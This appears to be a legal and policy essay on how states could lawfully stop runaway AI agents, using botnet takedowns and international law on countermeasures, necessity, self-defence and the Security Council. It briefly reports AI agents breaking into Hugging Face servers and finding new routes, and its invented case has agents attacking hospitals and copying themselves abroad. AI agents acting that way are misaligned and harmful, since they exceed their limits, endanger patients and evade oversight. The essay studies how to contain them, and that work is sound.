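German police prepared a file disguised as an update to the Emotet malware. Foreign police and the FBI delivered it through a server outside the United States that the criminals had used to send real updates. Once a computer had downloaded the file, Emotet could no longer communicate with the criminals. The file also contained a timer, and *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (Dissent, 2021) reported that it began uninstalling Emotet from all the infected devices on 25 April 2021.

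Slides from the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main, the German prosecutors' office on the case, describe a more limited cleanup. The police file ended all of Emotet's processes and kept them from restarting, but left Emotet's program file quarantined on each computer. The police also did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had already installed. Nine days before the timer ran out, German federal police published a signature that helped owners find what was left.

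### The FBI deletes web shells

In January and February 2021, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, email software that many organisations run on their own machines. They left behind web shells, small scripts that let them control a server remotely. The FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a public warning on 10 March, but hundreds of web shells were still on American servers at the end of the month.

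A magistrate in Houston authorised the FBI to deal with web shells on infected Microsoft Exchange servers, according to The Washington Times (2021). On 13 April the FBI searched hundreds of servers for the web shells, copied them as evidence and deleted them. It had not told the owners or obtained their consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. Officials warned in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* that owners might still have to repair the flaws and expel hackers from their networks.

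This operation stayed inside one country, and it was quick. The FBI acted 34 days after the public warning.

### One judge for many districts, but only at home

American federal courts cover 94 districts, and a magistrate can normally authorise a search only in her own. A 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure made two exceptions for searches over the internet. A magistrate in a district where part of the crime may have happened can issue a warrant for computers elsewhere if somebody has hidden the computers' location by technical means. She can also do so when investigators are looking into criminal damage to computers in five or more districts. Without the second exception, the FBI might have had to apply to a judge in every district with an infected server.

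The rule covers searching, seizing and copying. In the Exchange case, the government treated deleting a web shell as part of seizing it. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant, but they may do this after the search and by email.

The warrant has no force abroad and does not give the FBI another country's permission to search a computer there. When the Justice Department proposed the change in 2013, it told the rules committee that it was not asking for power to search computers in foreign countries. The department thought that if a computer with a hidden location turned out to be abroad, the warrant would still help show an American court that the search had been reasonable.

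In an AI incident, the exception for damaged computers could help the FBI remove an agent's leftover files and back doors from victims' machines, such as those of hospitals it had broken into. But the exception covers only computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation, which would usually exclude the operator's own machines. The FBI would therefore need some other power to stop the agent at its source.

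### PlugX, country by country

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that Chinese state-backed hackers had used PlugX, a spying program, against governments and businesses in the United States, Europe and Asia since 2014. Courthouse News reported that the French security company Sekoia discovered a control server in September 2023, and that French police controlled the infrastructure by July 2024. To remove PlugX, the police only had to send a self-delete command that the hackers had built into the program.

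France led the operation to delete the PlugX malware, and the FBI joined for computers in the United States. The FBI first tested the deletion commands and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, established that they did not disturb an infected computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. A federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine successive warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It notified the owners through their internet providers. The Record noted that the department kept the operation secret until January.

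Sekoia could technically have sent the command to infected computers all over the world, but it let each country decide whether to clean the computers on its own territory, an approach it called "sovereign disinfection". As a result, computers stayed infected wherever the authorities declined or did not reply. Although China's hackers had written the program, the participating countries did not need China's consent because they were cleaning computers at home.

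The command had a technical limit too. PlugX spread on USB sticks, and an infected stick in somebody's drawer could not receive it.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame is a series of joint police actions, begun in 2024, against programs that criminals use to get into computers. In June 2026 the participants targeted SocGholish, which showed visitors to hacked websites a fake browser update. They cleaned 14,971 websites, including those of restaurants and garages, according to the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*. Dutch officers removed malicious code and back doors from the sites, then told the owners to change their passwords.

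Security.NL's *Politie haalt SocGholish-botnet offline, zet bij opschonen hackbevoegheid in* reported that authorities used the Dutch police's statutory hacking power to clean up the sites in the Netherlands. The procedure for using this power is long. WODC (2022), the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, describes a feasibility study, a trial set-up, advice from a review committee, a decision by the country's top prosecutors and authorisation by an investigating judge.

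The latest phase of Operation Endgame ran from 9 to 11 November 2026 and targeted Gootloader, which spread through fake legal documents, the remote-control program CastleRAT and the password thief StealC. The operation's press release reports 235 servers, 257 domains and 681 cleaned websites. The Dutch police's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026) reports that all 14 Gootloader servers were in the Netherlands, and that Dutch officers had taken down 80 of the 102 StealC servers. American authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers with court authorisation, according to dpa-AFX's *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026).

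| Operation | Date of the clean-up | Machines | Legal basis | Known preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January to April 2021 | About 1.6 million computers worldwide | National powers, with a warrant in the United States; critics dispute the German basis | About two years |
| Exchange web shells | 13 April 2021 | Hundreds of American servers | One American magistrate's authorisation | 34 days after the public warning |
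| PlugX | 2024 to 3 January 2025 | About 4,258 American computers and networks, and others abroad | A French-led legal framework; nine American warrants | About 11 months from finding the server to the first American warrant |
| Endgame, June 2026 | 15 to 19 June | 14,971 websites | National law; the hacking power in the Netherlands | — |
| Endgame, November 2026 | 9 to 11 November | 681 websites | National law; court authorisation in the United States | — |

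### How the countries divide the work

National police switched off these servers, each force acting in its own country. Dutch officers seized servers in the Netherlands, for example, and German officers seized those in Germany. Under the EU treaties, only national authorities may use coercive measures, but Europol's staff share information, trace money and help identify suspects. Europol also hosts a cybercrime taskforce of liaison officers from different countries, which Operation Endgame credits with keeping the national investigations aligned. According to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), Eurojust brought the authorities together to plan the June action and set up a channel for legal follow-up during the week it took place.

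The shared schedule matters because a criminal who loses a server in one country can move to a server in another. In March 2026, American authorities acted against the servers of four botnets while Canadian and German police targeted the people running them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*.

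Some investigators form a joint investigation team. In the EU, two or more states set one up by written agreement, for a particular case and a limited time, and outside countries can join. Wherever the team works, it follows local law and has a leader from that country. Foreign members may attend searches and, if the host state approves, carry out some measures themselves. They can also ask their own authorities to act without the formal request that one government normally sends another. This arrangement would suit an AI team well if the agreement were already in place, but negotiating one after an agent had escaped would take too long.

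The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, provides a faster way to start. Each of its roughly 80 member states must keep a contact point open at all hours. An officer in Canberra can call a counterpart in Washington at 3 a.m. to ask that data be preserved, and send the formal request later. The data must stay available for at least 60 days. The Medicare warning would have been better sent to one of these contact points than to a mailbox for tips from the public. But the contact points serve criminal investigations, the treaty does not require them to disconnect a machine at another country's request, and China and Russia are not members.

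### Article 32(b) still needs somebody's consent

Article 32(b) of the convention also lets police in one member state use a computer in their own country to access or receive data stored in another member state, without asking that state. They need the "lawful and voluntary consent" of a person with legal authority to disclose the data. For example, if a traveller lets police read her emails on a foreign server, the police do not need to involve the foreign government.

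Under this article, an AI team would need the operator's consent but not the host state's. A cooperative operator with logs in another member state could give the team access to them within minutes. If the operator refused, the article would not authorize access. The committee of member states that interprets the convention doubts that a cloud provider can validly consent for its customers, because it usually only holds their data. The article also covers only seeing and receiving data, not deleting a file or stopping a program.

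Russia cited even this narrow rule, Article 32(b), as a threat to its sovereignty when it declined to join the treaty. A treaty that let foreigners switch off machines remotely would meet much stronger resistance.

### Privacy, damage and computers abroad

Some object on privacy grounds that the police enter computers whose owners are not suspected of anything. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2008 that people have a right to the integrity of their computer systems, and German critics argued that the federal police exceeded their powers when they acted against Emotet. The critics had a point, because powers to collect evidence do not obviously include changing software on victims' computers. A government bill in the German parliament's records would give the federal police clear powers to fend off cyberattacks, which suggests that the old law left room for doubt.

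Defenders of these cleanups reply that a warrant can restrict the police to one malicious file, and that criminals are already reading whatever they like on an infected machine. This argument is persuasive when police delete a web shell, but it would be less so for an AI agent, because an investigator who wants to know what the agent did on a hospital's server may have to look at the patient records it opened.

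A cleanup can also break something, because police cannot know how thousands of strangers have set up their computers, and one may be running a machine in a factory. The FBI reduced that risk by testing the PlugX commands, and the German police did so by leaving Emotet's file in quarantine. In both cases the police had time to study the program and run it on their own computers first.

Acting on computers abroad raises the hardest problem. Emotet had infected 1.6 million computers around the world, far beyond the eight countries that took part in the operation, and the police file changed software on machines in countries whose courts had not approved it. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners did something similar to Qakbot, a botnet of about 700,000 computers. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced for the U.S. Department of Justice that they had uninstalled it "in the United States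 and around the world".

The stronger defense of these operations is that the owners were victims, the change to their computers was tiny and almost any government would have welcomed it. It is weaker to argue that the police only answered infected computers that had contacted their server, because the answer still changed a computer in another country. Governments seem to have accepted these operations without public protest, but they did so because of a shared dislike of botnets. If a foreign police force sent a shutdown command to a company's AI system in Shenzhen or San Francisco, that company's government would probably call it a violation of sovereignty.

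### What does not carry over to AI

Emotet's takedown took two years to plan, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face took over groups of its servers within hours. Governments could prepare in part before an incident by naming contact points, drafting court applications and rehearsing with large cloud providers how to isolate one customer's machines. But they could not test a command on an agent that nobody had seen yet.

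Botnet investigations are slow partly because criminals hide. An AI company has an address and a legal department, and a government with the right law can order it to act. Police investigating a botnet also need secrecy, so that suspects do not move their servers or destroy evidence. If an AI company wants its agent stopped, a response team could phone the company. But most police powers require a suspected crime, and a break-in that nobody told the agent to commit may not be one. A lawful company, unlike the criminals behind a botnet such as Emotet, can also lobby legislators and fight back in court, and its government may want to protect it.

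The programs were easy to disable. PlugX contained its own delete command, and Emotet accepted the police's file as an update. StealC's human operators rebuilt it after the June action, and the police had to find the new servers before they could act again in November, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. An AI agent could look for another route by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

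This makes the shared schedule more important and much harder to keep. The June action took place over five days. If copies of an agent were running in four countries, an hour between the first shutdown and the last might be enough for it to copy itself to a fifth, so the four governments would have to act within minutes of each other.

A model that its operator hosts is something like a control server for every agent built on it. Escaped copies have no such centre.

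Police have also faced Sality, a botnet dating from 2003 that had no centre because infected computers passed commands directly to one another. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike disrupted it with a "sinkhole", which draws infected computers into contact with the defenders' machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against Sality's domains at the same time. The infected computers still needed cleaning, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, began working with internet providers to find them and warn their owners.

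## What may other states do if the host state refuses?

If a host state protects an AI system, other states may do a lot on their own territory but little on the host state's. They may not send officials into its data centre, and many governments think even a remote shutdown could breach its sovereignty. A threatened state could try to excuse the breach, but the host state could dispute at least one condition of every excuse. Police, by contrast, were able to clean up botnets on computers abroad because hardly any government wanted to defend a botnet.

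An invented case helps to test them. A company from State A rents computers in a data centre in State B. One Friday night its AI agents, without being told to, break into hospital computer systems in State C, lock staff out of patient records and stop laboratory machines. By Saturday morning C's investigators have traced the agents to the data centre and sent B their evidence. The company does not answer the phone, and B replies that it will look into the matter next week.

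The closest published example is *Scenario 14* in an online legal toolkit from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In it, a group in one country uses ransomware to disable health care and town halls in another. Replacing the group with runaway AI agents would not greatly change the legal analysis, because a state's responsibility depends mainly on what its government did or failed to do.

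### What C may do without an excuse

Within its own territory, C can take the hospitals offline, block traffic from the data centre and order companies to cancel the keys that the agents are using. It can also ask A for help. A state may regulate its own companies even when they operate abroad, so A could order the directors to stop the agents from headquarters, without anyone entering B. This works only if A has a suitable law and the company can still control its agents.

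Other countries can help without touching anything in B. Nearly every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Its constitution lets a member suspend international traffic, including traffic that only passes through its territory, if it immediately notifies the other members. B's neighbours could therefore block the data centre's connections on their side of the border, although this would also cut off the data centre's other customers.

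Governments can also use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling an ambassador, though this would do little to help the hospitals that weekend. In September 2022 Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, which it blamed for a cyberattack on its government's systems.

If all this fails because the agents keep switching to servers in other countries, C has to consider acting on the machines in B.

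### Is either government responsible for the agents?

Some of C's possible excuses require B to have broken the law first. The rules on this come mostly from the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as a statement of existing law.

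Attribution means treating somebody's conduct as a state's own. A state answers for its own organs, bodies it has empowered to exercise public authority, people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control, and conduct it later adopts as its own. The company in the case is private and neither government directed it, so the attacks are not attributable to A or B. The test of control is strict. The United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice did not attribute their crimes to it, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in which they committed them. A government that has merely licensed a data centre or subsidised an AI company is much further from having such control.

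The answer could change if the operator belonged to the government, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. No international court has decided whether this rule covers an AI agent that acts against the instructions of the organ running it, but a government would have trouble explaining why it should be responsible for soldiers who disobey orders and less so for its software.

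B could also make the attacks its own by endorsing them. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and kept it going, and the Court held that this made it an act of the Iranian state. B's promise to look into the matter next week falls far short of endorsing the attacks.

### B's duty to control its territory

B may still have broken a duty of its own. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In its 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court held that Albania must have known about them, since it watched that coast closely, and should have warned the ships. It said that a state must not knowingly let its territory "be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

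Lawyers call this duty due diligence. An earlier version of CCDCOE's *Due diligence* describes it as an obligation of conduct, not prevention. B does not have to guarantee that nobody attacks C from its territory, but it must take reasonable steps once it knows about an attack. C's message on Saturday morning therefore also matters legally, because B can no longer claim ignorance. B can still say that it needs time to check the evidence. The law sets no deadline for this, and if B has few people who understand the logs, C might find it hard to show that Monday is too late.

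Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands have accepted that it does. So has the African Union, which considers the duty useful because private groups often carry out cyberattacks and are hard to identify, according to its position in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*. Israel and New Zealand have described it as a voluntary norm, according to the current version of *Due diligence*. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation.

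So C's case depends partly on where the data centre is. If B were France or the Netherlands, C could quote B's published position against it. If the agents were running in the United States, where many of the largest AI systems run, the US government could deny that it had a binding duty to stop them.

*Corfu Channel* also suggests limits on what C may do. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duties. The Court also rejected Britain's claim of a right to intervene to collect evidence for a court. C would be in a similar position if its team broke into B's data centre to copy logs.

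### Sending people and sending commands

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the classic statement of the limit on enforcement jurisdiction, the predecessor of today's World Court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. If C sent officers to unplug the machines in B, it would breach B's sovereignty, however little damage they did.

Remote action is more disputed. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, contains the views of international legal experts invited by the Tallinn centre. They agreed that a state violates another's sovereignty if it remotely causes physical damage there or makes it necessary to repair or replace physical parts. Some would also have included making it necessary to reinstall an operating system. They reached no consensus on operations with lesser effects, for example if C slowed the machines down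 or looked around and left.

The experts' second test does not depend on damage. A state also violates sovereignty by taking over work reserved for the other state's government, such as law enforcement. Their example was a police force that takes over a botnet's control servers abroad without consent to obtain evidence for a prosecution. Under this test, C's police could violate sovereignty just by copying the agents' logs. The legality of several of the botnet operations would also be doubtful.

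Governments also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that cyber operations can breach. According to Temple Law School's *A Victim’s Perspective on International Law in Cyberspace*, most states that have addressed the question, including Brazil, Canada, Costa Rica, Ireland and Japan, say it is. The United Kingdom regards sovereignty as a background principle, so a remote operation is unlawful only if it violates a more specific rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention.

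Even states that accept the rule set different thresholds. The African Union treats any intrusion as a breach, however small, and France has said any unauthorised entry into French systems may be one. Canada would overlook negligible effects. If C only blocked the agents' outgoing connections for an hour, it might not need an excuse under the British view, could argue about the size of the effect under the Canadian view, and would probably need an excuse under the African Union's. If C wiped the machines, most governments would expect it to justify doing so.

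### Countermeasures

One such justification is a countermeasure, which is a breach meant to make B stop its own unlawful conduct. It must be temporary and proportionate to the injury, it must not involve force, and C should choose one that it can undo. C does not have to respond in kind. Ireland has pointed out in its national position that the response to a cyber operation may include non-cyber measures, so C could, for instance, suspend a trade agreement.

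Before taking countermeasures, C must normally call on B to comply, announce its decision to take them and offer to negotiate. Costa Rica lists the same steps in its position. The commission's articles allow urgent countermeasures without the announcement and the offer, and a state whose hospitals are failing could surely rely on that exception.

Proportionality would probably not be C's main problem. The best-known case is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), about dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river to a power station on its own side. The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty but that taking 80 to 90% of the water in a shared river was disproportionate. Disconnecting a few hundred rented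 machines to restore a country's hospitals looks modest by comparison, though shutting down the whole data centre might not, particularly if B's own hospitals used it.

C's biggest difficulty is that it can take countermeasures only if B has acted unlawfully. The agents' attacks are not B's acts, so C would have to show that B failed to exercise due diligence, and B may reply that due diligence is not a binding duty. C would also act at its own risk, because if a tribunal later found that B had been checking the evidence in good faith and as fast as it could, B would have done nothing wrong and C's shutdown would be unlawful.

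In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a state gets no cooperation, enters the suspected state's networks without consent and then discovers that the other state's soldiers were responsible for some of the attacks. In an AI incident, C might well discover instead that B's government had no part in the attacks and did not understand them.

A remote shutdown also fits awkwardly with the purpose of a countermeasure, which is to pressure B to do its duty, because C would be doing that duty itself. C can reply that it is only bringing about the result B owes it. That seems reasonable, but it stretches a rule that governments designed for bargaining.

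Finally, a countermeasure excuses C only towards B. If the same machines also host a website for a ministry of State D, C has no excuse for the damage to D.

### May other countries join in?

A response team would probably include people from states that the agents had not harmed. Delerue, in *States’ Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, separates two arguments that governments often confuse. Third-party countermeasures respond to a breach of an obligation, such as the ban on aggression, that is owed to every state or to a whole group of states. An uninjured state takes collective countermeasures because the injured state has asked for help.

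The second kind would matter more to C, because B's failure to restrain the agents mainly breaches a duty to C. By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and Delerue found that only 11 had discussed countermeasures by uninjured states. Six clearly supported some form, but Austria, Colombia and Poland endorsed only third-party countermeasures. The other three, Costa Rica, Estonia and Ireland, clearly supported the kind C needs. New Zealand was open to it, France and Canada rejected it, and the positions of Britain and Denmark were unclear. Neither the United States nor China was among the 11.

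The disagreement may be narrower than that count suggests. Schmitt and Watts (2021) contrast Estonia's support for collective countermeasures in 2019 with France's express rejection of them a few months later. Delerue reads Estonia's 2019 statement as a plea to change the law. On that reading, both governments thought existing law did not allow collective countermeasures. Estonia went further in 2021 and listed them among an injured state's rights.

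The main argument for letting other states take countermeasures on a victim's behalf is fairness. A small country whose few specialists are busy helping its hospitals recover cannot also run an operation against machines abroad, so without helpers its right to take countermeasures may be worthless. Supporters also point out that a state under armed attack may ask others to fight for it, so it seems odd that a state may not ask for milder help. But if any state friendly to C may join in, a dispute over one data centre can turn into a confrontation between alliances, and every additional government has to judge B's guilt from evidence it did not collect.

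The World Court rejected such help in the Nicaragua case, holding that only the victims, not the United States, could have taken countermeasures. Delerue thinks this may not settle the question, because the American actions had involved force and the victims had not asked for them.

State practice offers little guidance. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, observes that governments seldom call their actions countermeasures, which makes it hard to tell what they believe the law allows. It uses attacks on health services as one example when discussing how far an uninjured state may help. Costa Rica suffered such an attack in 2022, when ransomware disrupted government ministries and then the public health service. It is still unclear what action, if any, anyone took against the groups or states that may have been involved.

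Foreign specialists can help without relying on collective countermeasures. Canada rejects such countermeasures but accepts that other states may assist an injured state that lacks technical or legal expertise, as long as the injured state alone decides how to respond, according to the text of its position reproduced by CCDCOE. D could go further and place its engineers at C's disposal, under C's orders and exercising C's public authority. Their actions would then count as C's conduct under the commission's articles. This would suit a response team, but D would still be responsible if it knowingly helped C do something unlawful. D's lawyers would therefore want to see C's legal case before the engineers started work, and ideally the two states would already have agreed on what that case must contain.

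### Necessity

Necessity does not require B to have done anything wrong, which makes it an attractive defence when B is slow, incapable or honestly unconvinced. Article 25 of the commission's articles, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), requires C's act to be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community as a whole. C also cannot use the defence if the obligation in question rules it out, or if C has contributed to the emergency.

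Hungary tried this defence in the Danube case, arguing that the dams would endanger wildlife and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that the environment could be an essential interest but rejected the defence because Hungary failed almost every other condition. The dangers were uncertain and mostly long-term, Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and it had helped cause the situation. The court added that a state cannot decide alone whether it meets the conditions.

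C is in a stronger position than Hungary was. Working hospitals are plainly an essential interest, and the peril has already arrived. If C isolates only the agents' machines, B's essential interests are probably safe. C's security may have been poor, but according to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state's contribution to the peril defeats the defence only if it is substantial. An unpatched server would probably not be enough, but the defence would be weaker if the health ministry had ignored years of warnings about the same flaw.

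It is much harder for C to show that its act was the only way to protect the hospitals. C loses the defence if it had any other lawful way to protect them, even one that cost more or was less convenient. B would ask why C did not take the hospitals offline and go back to paper, wait for A to give an order, or have the neighbours block the traffic. C needs a record showing that it tried these steps or could not have completed them in time. A response team could keep that record for C during its work.

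The defence is also hard for a team to rely on, because it protects a state when its own essential interests, or those of the international community, are in peril. A helping state whose hospitals are all working would find it difficult to invoke the defence except as part of C's operation. The excuse lasts only as long as the emergency, so C has to withdraw from B's machines once the hospitals are safe, and it may owe compensation for the damage it caused.

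Few courts have accepted a plea of necessity, as one would expect of an exception meant for extreme cases. After the *Torrey Canyon* wreck in 1967, governments wrote a treaty covering ships that threaten a coast with pollution rather than rely on necessity alone, but no such treaty exists for data centres.

### Self-defence

If C could claim self-defence, it could use force and openly ask other states to join in. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and C would have to report its actions to the Security Council immediately. The World Court reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. The *Tallinn Manual* takes the view that a cyber operation could qualify if it killed or seriously injured people or caused significant physical damage.

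An attack that disabled hospitals could reach that level if patients died, but governments have been reluctant to treat such attacks as acts of war. In June 2024 a ransomware group disabled the computer systems of a company that analysed blood samples for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Britain did not claim a right to strike back in self-defence.

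The attacker in the invented case is also not a state. The World Court has tended to treat self-defence as a right against attacks by states, and in 2005 it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also trigger that right. The United States and several of its allies believe they may act against an armed group if the state where it operates is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. They used this argument to justify air strikes on the Islamic State in Syria. Brazil, Mexico and others have objected that the argument lets powerful countries decide for themselves when a weaker one has failed to stop such a group.

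Self-defence is harder to claim against a runaway agent than against an armed group such as the Islamic State, which meant to attack people, because nobody meant to attack C's hospitals. In some past cases the Court has looked for an intention to harm the state claiming self-defence. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought that intention was irrelevant and that only an operation's scale and effects mattered. C could rely on their view, but it would be asking other governments to accept an armed response to what may have been an accident.

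Even then, C could use force only if nothing milder would work, so it could not bomb a data centre that B's neighbours could disconnect. Self-defence is therefore most plausible in a situation far worse than this one, with many deaths and a host state that blocks every milder option.

### The Security Council

The Security Council has the widest powers and does not need to find that B broke any law. It first decides, under Article 39 of the Charter, whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can call on B to take provisional measures under Article 40, such as isolating the machines while investigators check the evidence. It can also order measures short of force under Article 41 and authorise force under Article 42. These articles are in Chapter VII of the Charter, under which the UN's inspectors in Iraq got their powers.

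Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and could probably order every UN member to cut its connections with one data centre. The Council has also treated dangers without a human enemy as threats to peace. In September 2014 it described the Ebola epidemic in West Africa that way, although it did not use its powers to compel states.

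The Security Council also sometimes acts quickly. It condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day. On the day North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, it found a breach of the peace and called on the North to withdraw. It could do so because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings and so wasn't there to veto the resolution.

A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may veto action under Chapter VII. If B were the United States or China, it could veto such action against itself, and if the company came from either country, A could use its veto to protect the company.

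The Council is therefore most useful against a host state that no permanent member will protect with a veto, such as a small country that has rented out data centres to foreigners and cannot or will not control them. Even then, the Council has no standing forces to carry out a resolution, because no government has ever signed an agreement to provide them. After a veto, the General Assembly can recommend action, but it cannot oblige B to admit a team.

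### Would rival states attack anyway?

Some strategists expect the most powerful states to sabotage dangerous AI projects whether or not the law allows it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in 2025, as Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They think a state would see its survival at stake if a rival were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, by covertly degrading the training or physically damaging the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and they hope the threat alone would discourage a reckless race.

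Hendrycks also justifies the idea as self-defence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, his later reply to critics with Adam Khoja in AI Frontiers, argues that threatening sabotage can be proportionate when a rival is seeking complete power, and that international norms will adapt as they did to nuclear deterrence. Norms may change, but present law gives little support to this view. Training a model is not an armed attack. Even governments that accept self-defence against an imminent attack usually mean one that is about to happen, which does not cover a rival that might become dominant in a few years.

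Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and one misreading could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also warns that a government that sees too little of a rival's work might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

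*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM also requires AI projects to have computer security strong enough to keep out thieves but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. Nobody can keep security at that level for long, and it would be hardest for a company under attack from both thieves and rival states.

The critics would rather make countries less vulnerable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, which would give rivals less reason to launch them. Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects a series of separate, serious incidents more than one sudden leap in power, and the break-ins of 2026 look more like his forecast. But they do not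 rule out a sudden leap, which would involve systems that nobody has built yet.

C's emergency differs from the one MAIM is supposed to deter. C's hospitals have already stopped working, so it does not have to guess how capable a secret model is. C wants to stop particular machines and has no reason to set back B's whole industry. These differences make the legal and moral case for acting much stronger.

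But from inside the data centre, B may not be able to tell the difference. It would see a foreign government breaking into computers that may also hold its most valuable models. If B already expected rivals to sabotage it, it might treat the rescue as the first move of a larger attack and hit back. C could lower that risk by telling B, through a channel both already trust, which machines it is about to disconnect and for how long. The warning would give B a last chance to act itself, but it could also give B or the company time to move the agents.

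States could agree on such measures beforehand. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the parties would accept that "Protective Actions" meeting its requirements are not aggression. These could include cyber sabotage, seizure of AI chip clusters and military attacks on hardware. For a host state that had joined, this would be an extreme form of advance consent. The paper cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but the Charter binds nearly every country, while a new treaty would bind only those that joined it. If B did not join, C could rely only on the bases in the table.

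| Basis | What it permits | What blocks it in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at home and retorsion | Blocking traffic, cancelling keys, breaking off relations | Nothing in law, but the agents may find another route |
| Countermeasure by C | A temporary and proportionate breach of duties owed to B, without force, such as isolating the machines remotely | B can deny that it had a binding duty to stop the agents, or that it was too slow |
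| Collective countermeasure | The same, by states that C asks for help | Only Costa Rica, Estonia and Ireland clearly accept it; Canada and France reject it |
| Necessity | A breach that is the only way to save the hospitals, even if B did nothing wrong | Any other lawful way to protect them; serious harm to B's essential interests |
| Self-defence | Necessary and proportionate force, including by states that C asks for help | Probably no armed attack; disagreement about attackers that are not states; milder means |
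| Security Council, Article 41 | Binding orders short of force, such as cutting the data centre's connections | A veto, or fewer than nine votes |
| Security Council, Article 42 | Force, including to get a team into the data centre | The same, and some state has to provide the troops |
| Preventive sabotage (MAIM) | Nothing, under present law | No armed attack has occurred or is imminent; B may retaliate |

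## What has been proposed for AI, and what would each arrangement be able to do?

Very few of the proposals for AI incidents would let outsiders stop a system that its host state leaves running. Most concern warnings, planning or advice. One draft treaty goes much further, but no government has adopted it. For an emergency that lasts hours, the most promising design is probably for host states to write their consent into their own laws and data-centre licences beforehand, though this works only in countries that have done so.

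### The channel between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Within a week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold another exchange on AI by November, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

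Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. When EconoTimes published *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* on 17 November 2026, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

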